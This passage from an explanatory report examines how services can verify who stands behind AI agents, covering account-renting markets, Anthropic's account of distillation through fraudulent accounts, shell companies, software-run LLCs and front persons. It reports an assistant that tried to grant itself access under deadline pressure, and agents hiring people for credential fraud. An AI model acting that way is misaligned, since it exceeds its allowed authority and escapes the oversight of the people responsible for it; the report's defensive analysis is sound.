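In March 2021, Idena let accounts join a pool openly. Members no longer had to give an operator their keys to have their accounts managed, and operators saved money by running one computer node for the whole pool. The researchers manually examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for accounts that acted at the same time or in quick succession, and for rewards that went to the operator even though the account had earned them before joining the pool. With minor exceptions, every pool showed all the signs that someone other than the participants had the keys. The researchers then counted pools that sent each other money as one entity, which left 23 entities.

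| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 23 entities | At least 40% | 48% |
| The three largest | 19% | 24% |

The evidence is strong that operators had the keys to these accounts, but weaker on whether the participants understood the arrangement. A group of friends who trusted one member with their keys could leave the same transaction records as a puppeteer. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer puppeteering mainly from what they didn't find, such as advertisements for key-management services and complaints from cheated customers. Two operators with about 14% of all accounts said they paid people to take the tests. Another posted a video of children at work, but it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game. The researchers didn't interview participants. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, but the findings are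 hardly favorable to the project.

The 40% may also be too low, because the researchers did not examine 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

Idena limited the damage by giving each pool only one vote. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. They still received 70% of the rewards, which Idena paid per account. The ticket shop would find this remedy hard to copy because it relies on operators declaring their pools. Idena's operators did so because it saved them money, but a tout gains nothing by telling the shop which buyers belong together.

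### The trade in World accounts

World credentials were being sold on a black market before World's token launched. People in China, where sign-up wasn't available, were buying credentials based on iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). World said that people had been paid to sign up for a World ID that went to someone else's app, and put the number at "a few hundred instances" out of more than 1.7 million sign-ups at the time. That count included only the cases World knew about, and careful buyers and sellers would have been hard to detect.

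World responded by changing the in-person sign-up and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. The code links the person at the Orb to an app, so a changing code presumably makes it harder for a recruiter to send a picture of the buyer's code in advance. World also pointed out that a seller could reclaim the ID with a second scan, which, like Idena's locked rewards, gives buyers a reason to distrust sellers. This deterrent is weaker if the seller lives far from an Orb or expects further payments from the buyer.

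These measures did not end the trade. In August 2024, police in Singapore arrested four men and a woman and seized more than 200 phones, according to Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). Police suspect three of the men of recruiting people to sign up and then paying them cash for their accounts and tokens. Wong (2024) reports in *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* that police were investigating seven people by September. A World spokesperson told DL News that the suspects had no connection with the project and that the project was not under investigation.

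The suspected offence in Singapore was running a payment service without a licence, so the case shows little about whether renting out proof of personhood is itself illegal. The police warned that anyone who gives away an account will be liable if others use it for crime. That liability may deter some people, but it puts much of the risk on recruits who may have needed the money.

Face Auth came a few weeks after the arrests. It should make one-time sales harder, because a buyer would need the seller's face for each check. But WorldDAO admits that World's defences can't fully prevent collusion, and Idena's experience suggests that renting could replace sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that renting people becomes the next-best option when a network blocks account sales. A seller who answers messages and takes selfies on request is in effect working for the buyer.

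More recently, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World of creating a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. The allegation does not establish the market's size. Other services attract a similar trade. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes sites that claim to sell old accounts and accounts that have already passed know-your-customer checks.

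### What one identity costs

If a service can't detect renting, it can still make it unprofitable. Suppose a credential rents for *r* dollars and lets the renter create *k* identities at a service, and each identity is worth *v* dollars to them. Renting pays if

v > r / k

In a hypothetical example, renting a credential costs $20 and each identity is worth $15 to the renter. If the credential covers ten identities, each costs $2 and the renter gains $13 on each. If it covers only one, the renter loses $5.

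The service can also catch some of the identities before they are worth anything. If it catches a share *d* of them, renting pays only if v(1 − d) > r / k. This gives the share it has to catch:

| Identities per credential | Cost of each | Gain from each, if none are caught | Share to catch before renting stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20 | −$5 | None |
| 2 | $10 | $5 | One-third |
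| 5 | $4 | $11 | 73% |
| 10 | $2 | $13 | 87% |

At these prices, lowering the limit from ten identities to five barely helps, but lowering it from two to one makes renting unprofitable even without detection. A service with a strict limit can therefore deter renting with much less reliable detection.

The value of an identity depends on what the service gives each person. If a tout makes $15 on each seat and each person can buy four, one identity is worth $60 to the tout, so renting one for $20 is profitable even if the shop perfectly enforces a limit of one identity per person. The shop could sell fewer seats per person, but that would also restrict families and the teacher.

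The tout can also use the same rented credential at other ticket shops. If it provides one identity at each of five shops, the cost falls to $4 per identity. The shops can't detect this if the credential produces a different pseudonym at each. A shop that sets its limit by comparing the rent with its own losses will therefore underestimate what the credential is worth to a tout.

Actual prices are in the same range as the example. Besides the $30 World accounts, Porcelli cites a 2026 study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for humans. The tasks included credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median price of $25. Prices might rise for a popular concert or fall if a new group of people needs money.

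*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) defines C(*s*, *T*) as the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of *s* participants for *T* periods. If an attacker can buy a resource once, reuse it and move it between identities, this cost need not grow in proportion to *T*. If every identity needs something new and non-transferable in each period, the cost grows with both *s* and *T*.

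Buying 1,000 credentials at $30 each costs $30,000, whether the buyer keeps them for a month or a year. If the issuer required a fresh face match every month and each holder charged, say, $5 for it, a year of matches would cost 1,000 × 12 × $5 = $60,000. Maleki and colleagues place World ID among the systems where cost can grow this way, but only to the extent that nobody can resell, share or automate the credential. On Idena, puppeteers had to provide people for every round of tests, but every round also brought new rewards. Repeated checks therefore deter renting only if each check costs the renter more than the credential earns before the next one.

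A limit of one identity per person also discourages some holders from renting out their credentials, because they would give up their own turn. Maya won't rent hers out for a band she wants to see. But someone who has never heard of the band loses nothing by renting, and such people usually far outnumber the fans.

Porcelli mentions two designs, neither yet a standard, that would put the holder at greater risk. In one, tokens reveal their owner after too many uses in one place. In the other, a seller who helps a buyer use a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. The second might discourage people from renting to strangers but would do little to stop them renting to somebody they trust.

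### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Some buyers can pay far more than a ticket tout. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each.

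Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to spot. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic competes with the companies and uses these findings to argue for export controls, but it had direct access to the traffic.

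Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts relied on invented people, stolen details or willing holders. It does say that fraudsters most often went through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and it has since strengthened its checks on all three.

A strict one-account-per-person rule would have made the operation more expensive. At $30 per credential, 24,000 credentials would cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange. If each person could open ten accounts, the total would be $72,000, or less than half a cent per exchange. These figures are rough, since a buyer who wanted 24,000 credentials might drive up the price or fail to find enough holders. Even so, a company that trains AI models could probably afford the larger sum. Proof of personhood is a better defence against someone who earns a few dollars per account than against a company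 that wants the product itself.

A personhood check might also not solve the problem. Some requests in the reseller's network came from ordinary customers, who were real people but not necessarily the people named on the accounts.

### Signs of renting, and who else shows them

Anthropic noticed the DeepSeek accounts partly because they behaved identically, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The Idena researchers relied on similar signs. Each of them also fits some honest users:

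| Sign | Why renting produces it | Honest users who also show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many credentials on one device or network address | One operator manages them | Families with a shared tablet, students in a hall of residence, library users, customers of the same agent company |
| A shared payment card or delivery address | The operator pays and collects | Parents, carers, office assistants, people without a bank card |
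| Actions at the same moment or in the same pattern | One program controls all the accounts | Fans when a sale opens, users of the same shopping agent |
| Rewards or purchases that all end up with one person | The operator keeps the proceeds | Couples, clubs, cooperatives that share their earnings |
| Enrolment in one country and use in another | A recruiter found the holder abroad | Migrants, refugees, travellers, VPN users |
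| A new device or key soon after enrolment | The buyer has taken over | People who have lost, broken or replaced a phone |
| Activity at all hours | An agent or a team is at work | Shift workers, anyone whose own agent runs overnight |
| Slow or failed responses to a fresh face check | The operator has to find the holder | People with disabilities, poor cameras or patchy connections |

Adding up the signs can mislead, because several may have the same innocent explanation. A family of five may share a tablet, a card and an address, and all of them may place orders the minute a sale opens. A scoring system that treated these four signs as independent evidence would greatly overestimate the probability that the family was a tout.

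The signs may also become harder to detect once services act on them. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that Idena's operators had little reason to hide because nobody punished them, and expect future puppeteers to disguise their transactions. Anonymous credentials also remove some of the evidence. A service can easily connect two orders with the same delivery address, but two page visits with blind-signed tokens may share only a network address.

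A service should therefore generally treat the signs as grounds for another check, not for refusal. The best check is easy for an honest customer but hard for someone using rented credentials. The ticket shop could require a fresh proof at the door, with a face match, from the phone that bought the seats. Maya would be there anyway with her three friends. The tout would have to bring someone whose credential he had rented to the concert for every four seats. Someone who bought the tickets as a present or fell ill that day would need help from the box office, but staff can deal with a few such cases more easily than the website can judge thousands of orders.

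## Front people and shell companies

Suppose an agent asks the ticket shop to reserve 300 seats for a company called Northgate Events, which promises to pay $18,000 in 30 days. The agent's signature is valid, a delegation credential covers the order, and the company's director, Tom, has passed a liveness check. Tom may still be a front person, who appears as the principal while somebody or something else directs the agent. Northgate may be a shell company, which has a legal identity but little or no business of its own.

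A company can hide a buyer better than a rented credential can. One person can set up many companies, companies can own other companies, and a company can keep placing orders after its founders have left.

### How a service checks a company

The shop needs to know whether Northgate exists, whether Tom may act for it, and who really owns or controls it.

The shop can easily check that Northgate exists by looking it up in the official register of the state or country where it was formed and confirming that it is still active. A match shows that someone filed the papers and paid the fee. Shell companies pass this check because they are real companies. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, they often take hours or days to set up and cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most serve legitimate purposes, for instance as holding companies.

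Whether Tom may act for Northgate depends on the company's rules, which may let a director sign alone or require a second signature. The World Bank's specialist rated today's infrastructure weak on this point, and Biometric Update reports that the proof often rests on administrative records alone. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is one of the better systems. If a Finnish company wants its employee Aino to deal with an online service, it works roughly like this:

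1. Someone with the legal right to represent the company logs in to Suomi.fi and gives Aino a mandate for a particular kind of business, with an end date.
2. Aino logs in to the service with her own digital identity and says she is acting for the company.
3. The service asks Suomi.fi whether she may. Suomi.fi checks official registers and the mandates on file, then answers.

Because the service checks at the time of the request, it can catch a change that a stored credential would miss. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a finance director who still holds a delegation that the company has amended. But the mandate names Aino, not her agent, so the agent still needs a delegation credential from her, and the service should check that the company lets her delegate her authority.

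The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) puts similar evidence into credentials that a company's representatives carry. It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. An issuer authorised by GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, checks Northgate and signs a credential containing its code. With Northgate's approval, the issuer then checks Tom's identity and position and signs a second credential that names him as director. Tom can use his key to sign a delegation for the agent. The shop checks each signature in turn, back to GLEIF, and makes sure nobody has revoked any of the credentials.

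This is good evidence that Tom holds the post, but it doesn't show who tells him what to sign. The code's public record can list parent companies but not the people who own them.

The shop has to look for Northgate's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. It can ask for an ownership chart and multiply the shares along each chain. If Ana owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of Northgate, her share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. EU rules generally treat someone with at least 25% as a beneficial owner, so Ana would count. If five front people each held 20% of Northgate for her instead, none would reach the threshold. Ana would still be the beneficial owner because control counts too, but the chart wouldn't show her control.

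### How easily can someone buy an untraceable company?

International rules require that authorities be able to find out who owns a company. This depends largely on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, which are supposed to ask for proof of identity. To test whether they do, Findley and colleagues invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in the consultants' names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

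The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for a Muslim charity. Other versions mentioned the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

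A reply counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo ID. Of all the replies, 48% fell short of this, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Findley and colleagues also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer that required no documents. This is 1 divided by the share of emails that led to such an offer:

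| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Mentions the international rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentions penalties or the US tax authority | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers extra money | 16.6 | Not tested |

Customers who looked corrupt had about as easy a time as those who looked harmless. Location mattered more. Customers needed an average of 7.8 approaches in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, the reverse of what most people would expect. Only 10 of the 1,722 providers in the US sample asked for notarised documents. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in rich countries complied less.

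In *Global Shell Games*, offering providers extra money didn't make an anonymous company easier to get. Offers to set up a company without documents fell from 8.7% of emails to 6.0%, a drop that could be chance. The summary says the money led fewer providers to follow the rules, and full compliance did fall, from 18.9% to 14.2%.

Many providers never replied, including 77% in the US sample. Silence might have been a polite refusal of a suspicious client, so the researchers sent these providers a harmless follow-up under a new name. More than 90% ignored that as well, which suggests that most of the silence was unrelated to risk.

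The researchers collected offers but did not buy companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. They found the providers through Google, so they missed any that don't advertise. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the experiment to 2011–12, and many countries have changed their rules since, so the percentages may no longer hold. But the method now takes much less effort. An agent can write to a hundred providers in a minute, so having to try 12 or even 25 of them is hardly an obstacle.

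### Registers of owners in the United States and the EU

The United States briefly required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN. The Treasury suspended the requirement for US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

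The Treasury describes the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. The ticket shop has lost little directly, because the law never let ordinary businesses search the database. But investigators and banks have lost a record they could use to check what a US company says about who owns it.

The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* explains that a company applying for a federal tax number must still name a "responsible party", who has to be a person and not another company (government bodies are exempt). This person must control the company and manage its funds. A nominee, who acts in name only, doesn't qualify, as the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* also notes. The ticket shop can't look up the responsible party either, and an applicant willing to lie can name a front person.

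EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners. A 2018 law opened them to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022 because it intruded too much on owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. These can include anyone about to do business with a company who wants to avoid money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

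An EU ticket shop might therefore be able to look up the registered owner of a suspicious corporate customer, but it probably couldn't check every order this way. The register would also show mostly what the company had declared, so if Northgate had declared Tom as its sole owner, the shop would find Tom's name.

### A company with no members

Tom at least gives the shop somebody to question. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a US company could have no human owner or manager at all. The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, aren't personally responsible for its debts. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

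1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The founder leaves.

The program could then sign contracts, own property and hire a lawyer in the company's name. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern concludes that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, because it isn't on the law's list of rules that an agreement can't change.

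The main legal critic is Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer objects that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the law's purpose even if it fits the wording. Bayern replies that single-member companies once seemed just as strange, and that one willing state would be enough, since other states generally accept internal arrangements that a company's home state allows.

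Bayern also describes a version that avoids the objection. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has a member, as the law requires, but neither has a human member. This version seems stronger, since a court would have to disregard a formally valid membership to stop it. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), which Bayern co-wrote, considers variants under English, German and Swiss law.

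In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the technique could work but warns against it. LoPucki argues that companies run by software would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program or deter it with the threat of capture. The program would trade under the company's identity, which would hide that it was a program. A state that banned such companies would achieve little, because they could move to another state, and states compete for their fees.

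Some of this is speculative, but the warning also rests on the fact that US states can't tell who controls the companies they charter. So the shop can't tell a memberless company from one with a secretive owner. A criminal with a capable agent may not need Bayern's technique, because an ordinary anonymous company would hide the agent just as well.

Even if a company has no members, there could still be somebody to sue. Bayern notes that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs, so a designer who negligently released a dangerous system could still have to pay if the victim could find them. If nobody can trace an owner, it may also be unclear who is allowed to take over the system. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that property law can assign abandoned property to a new owner, but that AI systems able to copy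 and govern themselves complicate those rules.

### What anyone has tried by 2026

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software. The closest thing to a practical test came in May 2026, when ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews reported that the company was in Ohio, and Unchained reported that Manfred had obtained a federal tax number and held an insured bank account. Later, ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told two agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and they agreed on a contract for a logo.

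Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is somewhat cautious about the Manfred story because it comes from the developer. Even if every detail is right, the story only shows who filled in the forms. A tax number requires a human responsible party, so the application presumably named a person. Naïve, which sells a similar service, requires all founders to pass an identity check before its software files the papers.

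Delaware may go further by allowing an "artificial intelligence company" run day to day by an AI agent (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Its one member would have to keep it adequately funded but, barring fraud or wilful lawbreaking, would not otherwise be liable for its debts. The company would have to log its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity. A committee would decide which companies could take part, and officials could suspend them. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

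Nay founded Norm Ai, which is helping to build the scheme, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would help run it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also points out this conflict of interest. Still, the disclosure rule would require a corporate customer to tell the ticket shop that a program is in charge, which companies rarely do. The rule wouldn't necessarily lead the shop to a human, because the company's member can be another company.

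### People who lend their names

Anyone who needs a human for the paperwork can pay one. The best-documented cases involve remote workers from North Korea, whose government uses their wages to get around sanctions. The workers apply for jobs at US companies under American identities. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where someone plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad.

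Christina Chapman hosted such laptops at her home in Arizona. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The US Department of Justice said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

Chapman's associates used the identities of victims, whereas the men in a Georgia case closer to Tom's situation lent their own names. Three pleaded guilty in November 2025 to letting workers abroad use their identities and to hosting the employers' laptops. Two also appeared for drug tests in the workers' place. According to the Department of Justice, employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the three, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Their combined share was under 5% of the salaries, and most of the money went abroad.

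The drug tests show how in-person checks can fail. The employers tested a real man whose name matched the application, but he wasn't doing the job. A liveness check on Tom has the same weakness.

These schemes needed human recruiters, but since early 2026, marketplaces such as RentAHuman have let AI agents hire people directly for tasks in the physical world. Most of this work can be harmless. Maya's agent, for example, might pay a courier to collect her tickets. But some jobs are not, such as the credential fraud that Mehta found. An agent could hire one person to sign as director, another to collect the post and a third to answer the phone. None of them would need to know about the others, and each might honestly believe that a human ran the company.

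### Tests of real backing

Since documents can't show who is in charge, the ticket shop has to look at what the supposed principal can do. The IRS's definition of a responsible party is a useful guide. In its archived 2012 wording, *Responsible Parties and Nominees* says that being able to fund a company, or being entitled to its property, isn't enough without authority to direct it. A child who will inherit a business, for example, isn't its responsible party. The shop can ask four similar questions about control.

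To test whether Tom can stop the agent, the shop could call him on a number it found independently and ask him to pause the order while he is on the line. If he can do it at once, he has some power over the agent, whatever his other arrangements. If he has to message someone first, that person is probably in charge. An honest employee may also need a manager's approval, but can usually say who the manager is and put the shop in touch with them.

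The shop can check who gains from the request by looking at where the seats and any refund would go. If Northgate wants its refund sent to an unrelated company, Tom may not be the one who benefits. In the Georgia case, the split of the wages would have revealed the arrangement immediately, but no employer could see it. The shop often won't be able to see who gains either. Even when it can, a person who gains nothing isn't necessarily a front, because ordinary employees don't profit from what they buy for their company.

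If something goes wrong, Tom's promise to pay is worth no more than what he owns. A deposit, an insurance policy or a guarantee from somebody with known assets is much better evidence that the shop will get its money. But it is poor evidence of who is in control, because a hidden funder can put up a deposit through Tom.

The shop can ask Tom to explain the request. Someone who is really organising an event for 300 people should know what it is for and who is coming. The shop can also offer a choice, such as worse seats on Friday or better ones on Thursday, and see whether Tom can decide. This test is the easiest to cheat, since the agent can feed Tom the answers as he speaks. A real organiser who is nervous or forgetful might also fail it.

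### Following one order to the end

Suppose that Tom answered an online advert and gets $300 a month to act as Northgate's director. He approves whatever appears on his phone. A second company, Harbour Holdings, pays Northgate's bills, and nobody at the shop knows who owns Harbour. The order for 300 seats would do well in most of the checks:

| Check | What the shop finds | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
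| Signed request | The agent runs on a well-known operator's service | The operator's customer |
| Delegation credential | Tom's key signed a permission for 300 seats | Whether Tom made the decision |
| Proof of personhood | Tom is real and has enrolled once | Whether he acts for himself |
| Company register | Northgate exists and is active | Whether it does any business |
| Right to represent | Tom is the director and may sign alone | Who instructs him |
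| Beneficial owner | Northgate's own statement names Tom | Whether the statement is true |
| Source of payment | A small deposit came from Harbour | Who owns Harbour |
| Call to Tom | He can't pause the order and asks for an hour | Who he contacts in that hour |

The first six checks all lead to Tom or to Northgate's paperwork, so passing all six is hardly better evidence of control than passing two or three. Only the payment and the call suggest that someone else is involved, and neither reveals who. Harbour's bank may know its owner, but it won't normally tell a ticket shop. The police could ask the bank, but they would have to start again if Harbour's owner is another front person.

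There may also be nobody at the end of the chain. The founder might have set up Harbour to fund an agent that trades in tickets, then lost interest or died. The agent would keep paying Tom from its profits and Tom would keep approving orders, with no one but each other to supervise them. To the shop, this would look the same as a company with a secretive human owner.

### Is it enough that somebody is liable?

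Some would say the shop is asking for too much. A business that sells to a large company rarely knows who decided on the purchase, and it doesn't need to, because the company will have to pay. On this view, a service needs someone it can hold liable. Whether that person controls the agent is their own problem, and being liable gives them a good reason to take control.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make a version of this argument for Delaware's proposal. They expect AI systems to trade whether or not the law allows for it, and would rather give victims a defined defendant with money than see the activity move offshore. The argument is strongest where the harm is financial and the money is already available. If Northgate pays the $18,000 in advance, the shop can't lose it, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a human, a committee or a program chose the seats.

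It is much weaker when the liable person has nothing to lose. Let *f* be the fee for acting as a front person, *A* the assets that a court could take, *H* the harm and *q* the chance that the victim manages to collect. A front person who thinks only about money will accept if

f > q × (the smaller of A and H)

Suppose Tom has $4,000, the unpaid bill is $18,000, and the chance of collecting is 10%. His expected loss is $400, so two months of his fee would more than cover it. Even if the shop sued and won, it would be $14,000 short. Raising the penalty on paper wouldn't change either result, because Tom can't pay more than he has. (Prison might deter him, as it might have deterred the men in Georgia.)

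Fasken reports that critics of Delaware's plan ask what happens when an AI-run company causes more damage than it can pay for, and whether insurance or a parent company's guarantee should be compulsory. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, fears that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. WHYY's *Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative amid reports of agents going rogue* reports that Patibanda-Sanchez says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

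According to Fasken, critics also argue that companies behave well only partly because they fear paying damages. Directors and employees can also lose their jobs or reputations or go to prison, and they have consciences. A member who only supplies money to a company run by a program may not learn of a bad decision in time to object.

So a liable person is enough when money can make up for the possible harm and someone has set that money aside. It isn't enough for enforcing a limit of four seats per person, because a tout with thirty funded companies could pay every bill and still take the seats. Nor is it enough when somebody needs to stop an agent that is doing damage. If Northgate's agent flooded the shop with orders on the morning of a sale, a guarantee might eventually pay for the lost business, but the shop would first need to reach someone who could switch the agent off.

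## Deciding how much proof a request needs

An order for 300 seats on credit justifies a phone call to the buyer's director, but a request to see the seating plan doesn't. A shop that treated them alike would either drive away most of its visitors or hand Northgate the seats. Shops should decide in advance how much proof each kind of request needs, because nobody will have time to work it out on the morning of a sale.

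### A procedure in four steps

1. Rate the harm the request could do if nobody stood behind it.
2. Work out which of the five questions about the agent, the delegation, the person, the count and control bear on that harm.
3. Ask for the least revealing proof that answers them.
4. Decide what happens if the proof fails or never arrives.

The shop should rate the harm by how much somebody could lose, who would bear the loss and whether anyone could undo it. Because agents are easy to copy, it should also consider what would happen if a thousand of them made the same request. One agent that holds four seats for ten minutes harms nobody, but a thousand could make every seat unavailable without buying any.

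How much proof a request needs also depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents governed by a single organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. The shop can switch off its own stock-keeping agent and can complain to a marketplace about another member's. It has neither option with a stranger's agent, so it needs more evidence before it acts.

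| Question | When the answer matters | Least revealing proof that usually answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent is this, and who runs it? | The service treats known operators differently | A signed request |
| Did someone delegate this task? | The action spends somebody's money or binds them | A delegation credential with limits and a pseudonym |
| Is that someone a real person? | The service reserves something for people | An anonymous proof of personhood |
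| Has the same person vouched for other agents? | The service allots something per person | A nullifier that works only at this service |
| Does the person control the agent, and will they answer for it? | Somebody may have to stop the agent or pay for damage | A live confirmation, a deposit or a named contact |

If the shop asked for Maya's passport instead, it would learn her date of birth and nationality but not whether she wanted the seats.

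The right response to a failure depends on what went wrong. If a signature doesn't match, or the order exceeds the credential's limits, the shop should refuse. If the agent brings no proof, giving it a smaller allowance usually makes more sense than refusing. If the issuer's server is down, the shop can hold the seats and try again.

Walmart has chosen to limit agents' purchases. In October 2026 it announced separate profiles for agents within a customer's account, according to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a spending cap, for example $50, $100 or $200.

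Asking a person to confirm a request live helps only if the agent can't give the confirmation itself. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a company assistant whose only job was to file requests for access. During a test, someone mentioned a deadline, and within seconds the assistant tried to grant the access itself. For risky requests, the article recommends a passkey tap or a biometric check, with a record of exactly what the person saw. Each approval should cover one request. If the connection drops and the agent tries again, the service should return the original receipt instead of acting twice.

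A service can't ask for human approval every time. DIF's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* warns that approval prompts stop working once there are hundreds of agents.

The procedure also has to handle agents that don't identify themselves, such as one in Maya's own browser, which can look just like Maya. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not that a human did the clicking. It recommends checking who sent each consequential request, what the person allowed, and whether the request falls within the service's own limits. The rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry." That can work on a separate channel for agents, but it won't stop an agent that uses the same channel as customers. On that channel, the service has to rely on limits that apply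 to humans and agents alike, such as spending caps, fresh confirmation before anything irreversible, and a way to undo mistakes.

### Ezra and the four clients

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity have proposed a common scale for how much a site should know about an agent's user. They call the initiative Trusted Agent Delegation, and Cloudflare published it on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*.

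The main example Biometric Update recounts is a personal assistant called Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the store can't prove who authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Sites have the same problem when they can't tell an AI agent's many users apart.

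The proposal rests on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that an agent coming between a user and a site should not change their business relationship or anyone's security responsibilities. The proposal mainly covers agents that run on somebody else's computers, not on the user's own device.

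A site would choose one of four levels according to the risk:

| Level | What the site can recognise | What it can do about abuse | What it still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The agent | Limit or block the whole agent | Which user is behind a request |
| Session | Requests from one running copy of the agent | End that session | Whether the same user starts another |
| Account | A user across sessions, by a stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Suspend that account | Whether the user has other accounts |
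| Unique | A user everywhere, by a government ID or a credential such as World ID | Limit or exclude that person | Whether the person asked for this action |

With the upper levels, a site can build a reputation for each user. A regular customer can keep their good standing even when their new agent looks like a bot, while someone who keeps changing identities never acquires a history. But first-time customers have no history either, so a site should set a lower limit for users without one rather than refuse them.

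The operator also has to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on reports of spam, so that the site needn't block the operator's other users. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it gives an agent or operator verified status. It already offers some customers a tool that can block one account by a scrambled user ID without blocking the agent's other users.

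An account identifier would help Ezra's bank more than the store, because the bank needs to tell one client from the other three. The store needs evidence that the client agreed to the purchase. An identifier doesn't show that, so the store would still need a delegation credential or a confirmation.

### Objections to the proposal

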